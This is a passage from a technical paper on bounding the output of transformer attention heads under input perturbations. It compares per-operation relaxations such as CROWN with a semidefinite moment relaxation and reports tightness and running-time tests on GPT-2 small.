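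Around a nominal input, every product has a linear part, which linear bounds can follow, and a curved part, the product of the two operands' changes. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on the weighted sum of the curved parts,

$$\Psi = \sum_o \lambda_o\,(x_o - \bar x_o)(y_o - \bar y_o),$$

where $o$ runs over the products and the bars mark nominal values. A per-operation relaxation places a plane above each term on the box of its operands, then maximizes the sum of the planes.

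Let the operands of one term have radii $r_x$ and $r_y$. At two opposite corners of the box, the term equals $|\lambda_o|\,r_x r_y$, so the plane must be at least this high at the centre, midway between them. At the nominal input all the operands are at the centres of their boxes at once, so the sum of the planes there is at least

$$\sum_o |\lambda_o|\,r_x r_y.$$

The verifier's upper bound cannot be lower than this, although $\Psi$ is zero at the nominal input. Changing a plane's slopes does not help, because lowering the plane at one corner raises it at the opposite corner and leaves the average unchanged. Ataei makes this argument for a single layer. In a deeper network, the planes chosen in later layers affect the weights $\lambda_o$, but Ataei shows that the leading term stays the same if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the perturbation shrinks.

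The true maximum of $\Psi$ can be much smaller, because a single input must make all the terms large at once. For example, let the input change $(s, t)$ range over a disc of radius 1.

| Curved part | True maximum | Sum of separate maxima |
|---|---|---|
| $s \cdot s + t \cdot t$ | 1 | 2 |
| $9\,s \cdot s + t \cdot t$ | 9 | 10 |
| $s \cdot s + s \cdot s$ | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, $s \cdot s$ reaches 1 only where $t \cdot t$ is 0, so adding their maxima gives twice the true maximum. In the last row, both terms are largest at the same point, so adding their maxima gives the exact maximum.

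More generally, let the curved part be a sum of squares with positive weights, written $\delta^\top A\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is an input change of length at most $\rho$. The true maximum is $\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $A$. A per-operation bound is at least $\rho^2$ times the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. The ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue is close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates the sum, and equals the number of dimensions if all eigenvalues are equal.

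In attention, bounding each product separately can be much looser than bounding the dot product as a whole. If the changes of a 64-dimensional query and key each range over a ball of radius $\rho$, the dot product of these changes is at most $\rho^2$. Each of the 64 separate products can also reach $\rho^2$, so a per-operation bound is at least $64\rho^2$. A trained head's weight matrices can make this factor of 64 larger or smaller. For the variance in layer normalization, Ataei calculates a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small, where tokens have 768 entries.

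The argument covers only the curved part. The output of a whole head also has a linear part, which can move the maximum to the border of the region, where a plane may touch the product. The argument therefore gives no minimum error for CROWN on a whole head. It also does not cover zonotopes that add terms from different products before bounding them.

### One matrix for all products

To bound the products jointly, Ataei uses a moment relaxation, a semidefinite program in which one matrix contains a variable for every pairwise product. Let the vector $\xi$ contain the changes of all the tokens and all the attention weights. The matrix is

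$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a real input, $Y = \xi\xi^\top$, so each entry of $Y$ is the product of two entries of $\xi$. The scores and the output are linear functions of the entries of $X$. The relaxation drops the equation $Y = \xi\xi^\top$ and requires only that $X$ have no negative eigenvalues and satisfy other constraints that hold for every real input.

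For $s \cdot s + t \cdot t$ on the disc, the entries $Y_{ss}$ and $Y_{tt}$ stand for the two squares. The disc gives the constraint $Y_{ss} + Y_{tt} \le 1$, so the relaxation returns the exact maximum of 1. The relaxation is also exact for sums of squares over a ball, where it gives the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace.

The semidefinite relaxation can be inexact over boxes. If all four entries in the earlier example $q_1k_1 - q_1k_2 + q_2k_1 + q_2k_2$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, the true maximum is 2, the semidefinite bound is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, and the separate McCormick envelopes give a bound of 4. The semidefinite bound is at most 1.783 times the true maximum for any sum of products between two groups of variables in centred boxes.

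#### The softmax and the values

As in the encoding for Gurobi, $a_j = e^{t_j}$, where $t_j$ is the logarithm of the attention weight. The inequality $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ is convex, and solvers can handle it without approximation as an exponential cone constraint. The opposite inequality is not convex, so the relaxation replaces the exponential with its chord over the interval of $t_j$. Wei and colleagues also used the exact exponential as the lower bound and a chord as the upper bound, but they bounded the weights without connecting them to the values.

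The chord's error grows with the width of $t_j$'s interval. For a width of 0.24, the largest error is 0.6% of the token's highest possible weight, and for a width of 2.65 it is 28%. These are the median widths that Ataei measured on GPT-2 at relative radii of 0.001 and 0.01.

The matrix also contains the product of each attention weight with the change of its own token. The relaxation can therefore capture a relation like the one in the earlier example, where the score rises as the value falls. Multiplying other valid constraints together, as in the reformulation-linearization technique, tightens it further. One such product turns out to be necessary. If $a_j$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then

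$$(a_j - l)(u - a_j) \ge 0,$$

and multiplying this out gives an upper limit on the matrix entry for $a_j^2$. In tests on small synthetic heads, the error shrank with the square of the radius when the relaxation included this limit. With a weaker limit, it shrank only slightly faster than the radius itself.

### An error proportional to the square of the radius

A bound that uses only score and value intervals can have an error proportional to the perturbation radius. In the example with score $t$ and value $2 - t$, the true maximum stays at 1 for any smaller range of $t$ around zero. The interval-based bound is 1.10 for $t$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and 1.01 for $t$ in $[-0.01, 0.01]$, so a radius ten times smaller gives an error about ten times smaller. The output of a head usually also moves in proportion to the radius, so the error remains a fixed share of that movement however small the perturbation.

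Ataei proves that the moment relaxation overestimates the worst case by at most

$$K + \eta R + \tfrac12 \sum_j (a_j^{\max} - a_j^{\min})\,\nu_j.$$

$K$ is the effect of the chords, and each chord's error grows with the square of an interval's width. $\eta$ bounds how much the product of the changes in the query and a key can shift a score, and $R$ is half the range of the values. The last term multiplies the range of each attention weight by $\nu_j$, which is how far token $j$'s value can move. When the radius is small, all three terms are proportional to its square, so dividing the radius by ten divides the error bound by about a hundred.

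The chords matter only for tokens whose values can exceed the output, because extra weight on any other token cannot raise the upper bound. The term $K$ accounts for this and predicted the error on GPT-2 better than the total chord error did (rank correlation of 0.93 versus 0.76).

The order of the error cannot be improved for this relaxation. Ataei gives an example, with a fixed query and one key that varies in a disc, where the error is proportional to the square of the radius.

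### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 12 in each of its 12 blocks, on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The moment relaxation covered query positions that attend to the first 5, 9 or 13 tokens. All of these tokens could vary, each within a ball around its normalized vector whose radius was a fixed fraction of that vector's length. The direction was that of the head's original output.

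Each token has 768 entries, but a head uses only 192 linear combinations of them, 64 each for the query, key and value. Replacing the entries with these combinations leaves the bound unchanged and makes the matrix about 16 times smaller. With 13 tokens, the matrix still has about 2,500 rows.

The relative gap is the difference between the upper bound and the worst output found, divided by the range over which the output moves. At a relative radius of 0.001, for queries that attend to 5 tokens, the median gap was 0.9% and every case was within 10%. At 0.01, for queries that attend to 5, 9 or 13 tokens, the median was 13.5% and 37% of cases were within 10%. For a like-for-like comparison, the median at 0.01 with 5 tokens alone was 9.8%.

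The next table compares median relative gaps for five-token inputs. The greedy bound finds the worst attention weights that the score intervals allow and lets the values vary independently of those weights.

| Query | Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy bound | Moment relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
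| Fixed | 0.02 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.002 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 0.005 | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

With a fixed query, the exact worst case is known, so these gaps are real errors. With a varying query, the gaps are measured against the worst input that a local search found, so they may be overstated if the search missed a worse one. A large overstatement is unlikely, because the same kind of search found the exact worst case in all the fixed-query cases with five tokens.

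The moment relaxation was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases, and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. Both CROWN methods used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, so the older, looser softmax bounds do not explain the difference. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 iterations changed the median ratio of its gap to the moment relaxation's by less than 0.1%. This agrees with the argument about slopes, which does not strictly cover a whole head.

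CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, or slightly faster. The moment relaxation's advantages on GPT-2 are therefore a smaller constant and a proof that the error stays second-order in the radius.

At a radius of 0.01, letting the query vary increased CROWN's median gap by a factor of 19 and the moment relaxation's by a factor of about 4.5. Part of this increase comes from the intervals of the logarithms of the attention weights, which became about 2.4 times as wide. An error that grows with the square of this width would become about 5.8 times as large, which is enough to account for the moment relaxation's increase but not CROWN's.

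These radii are small because the scores are very sensitive to the normalized tokens. When the query varied, the widest interval for the logarithm of a weight had a median width of about 250 times the relative radius, so it reached 1 when tokens moved by 0.4% of their length. On synthetic heads with three keys, the moment relaxation was 125 times as tight as the greedy bound at a width of 0.05, 6 times as tight at a width of 1, and 1.6 times as tight at a width of 8. At a relative radius of 0.01, 94% of the GPT-2 cases had widths between 1 and 8.

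#### Running time

With a varying query, the median solve took 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13, so the time grew roughly as the cube of the number of tokens. If that growth continued, a head that attends to 100 tokens would take about two days, provided the matrix fitted in memory. Ataei describes a version with many small matrices instead of one large one. The same error bound applies to it, and its size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but he did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

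CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. It could bound more than 1,000 parts of a split problem in the time that one semidefinite solve takes with five tokens. The comparison did not include a verifier that splits the problem, such as GenBaB, so it does not show which approach gives the tighter bound in equal time.

### Splitting the scores

When the moment relaxation is too loose, Ataei splits the interval of a score at its midpoint. This divides the inputs into two groups, each with narrower intervals for the attention weights and therefore tighter chords.

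He tested this on one prompt with five tokens, using up to 24 solves per head. He measured the bracket, which is the difference between the upper bound and the largest output found, as a share of the output's range. At a relative radius of 0.01, the median bracket fell from 0.087 to 0.020. At a radius of 0.002, it fell from 0.037 to 0.005 on the 24 hardest heads. Each solve takes 22 seconds, so 24 solves take about nine minutes per head.

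These tests split the score with the largest chord error, but that score may belong to a token whose value is too low to affect the maximum. A better rule computes the error bound for both halves of every possible split and picks the split whose larger bound is smallest. On 72 heads, this rule reached a median bracket of 0.013, compared with 0.029 for the simpler rule.

Splitting scores does not narrow the tokens' ranges, so the error bound's $\eta R$ term, which comes from the product of the changes in the query and a key, stays the same however many times the verifier splits scores. This term is zero only if the query is fixed. To reduce it, a verifier would have to split the ranges of the tokens, each of which has 192 relevant coordinates.

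### From one head to several blocks

Certifying one head does not prove that a language model's answer stays the same. In the GPT-2 tests, the tokens varied independently after normalization, so the moment relaxation did not have to handle the division by the standard deviation. To certify a change to the text, a verifier would also have to track its effect through the normalization, the other heads, the feed-forward layers and all the later blocks, where errors can compound.

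As a first step, Ataei tested how loosely CROWN bounds the curved part of an entire GPT-2 block. He subtracted the block's linear approximation from its output and measured the remainder along the direction to which a head in the next block responds most strongly. He varied one input token, with relative radii from 0.0005 to 0.002.

Based on the separate maxima of the block's operations, CROWN's bound on the curved part of the block should exceed the true maximum by a median factor of 140, with individual cases between 33 and 722. At radii up to 0.001, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of these separate maxima, and the rank correlation between its predicted and actual looseness across cases was 0.98. The curved part is small compared with the linear part at such radii, so the factor does not mean that CROWN's bound on the whole block is 140 times too wide.

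The difference between the trace and the largest eigenvalue explains a median factor of only 11. Another factor of about 14 arises because separate bounds cannot account for cancellation between terms of opposite sign, and because the two operands of a product are not largest at the same input.

If the softmax counts as a single operation, the GELU activations and the products of attention weights and values account for 79% to 92% of the sum of separate maxima. Query-key products contribute less, probably because only one token varies in this test. A query-key product is nonlinear only when both factors vary, which happens here only when the changed token attends to itself.
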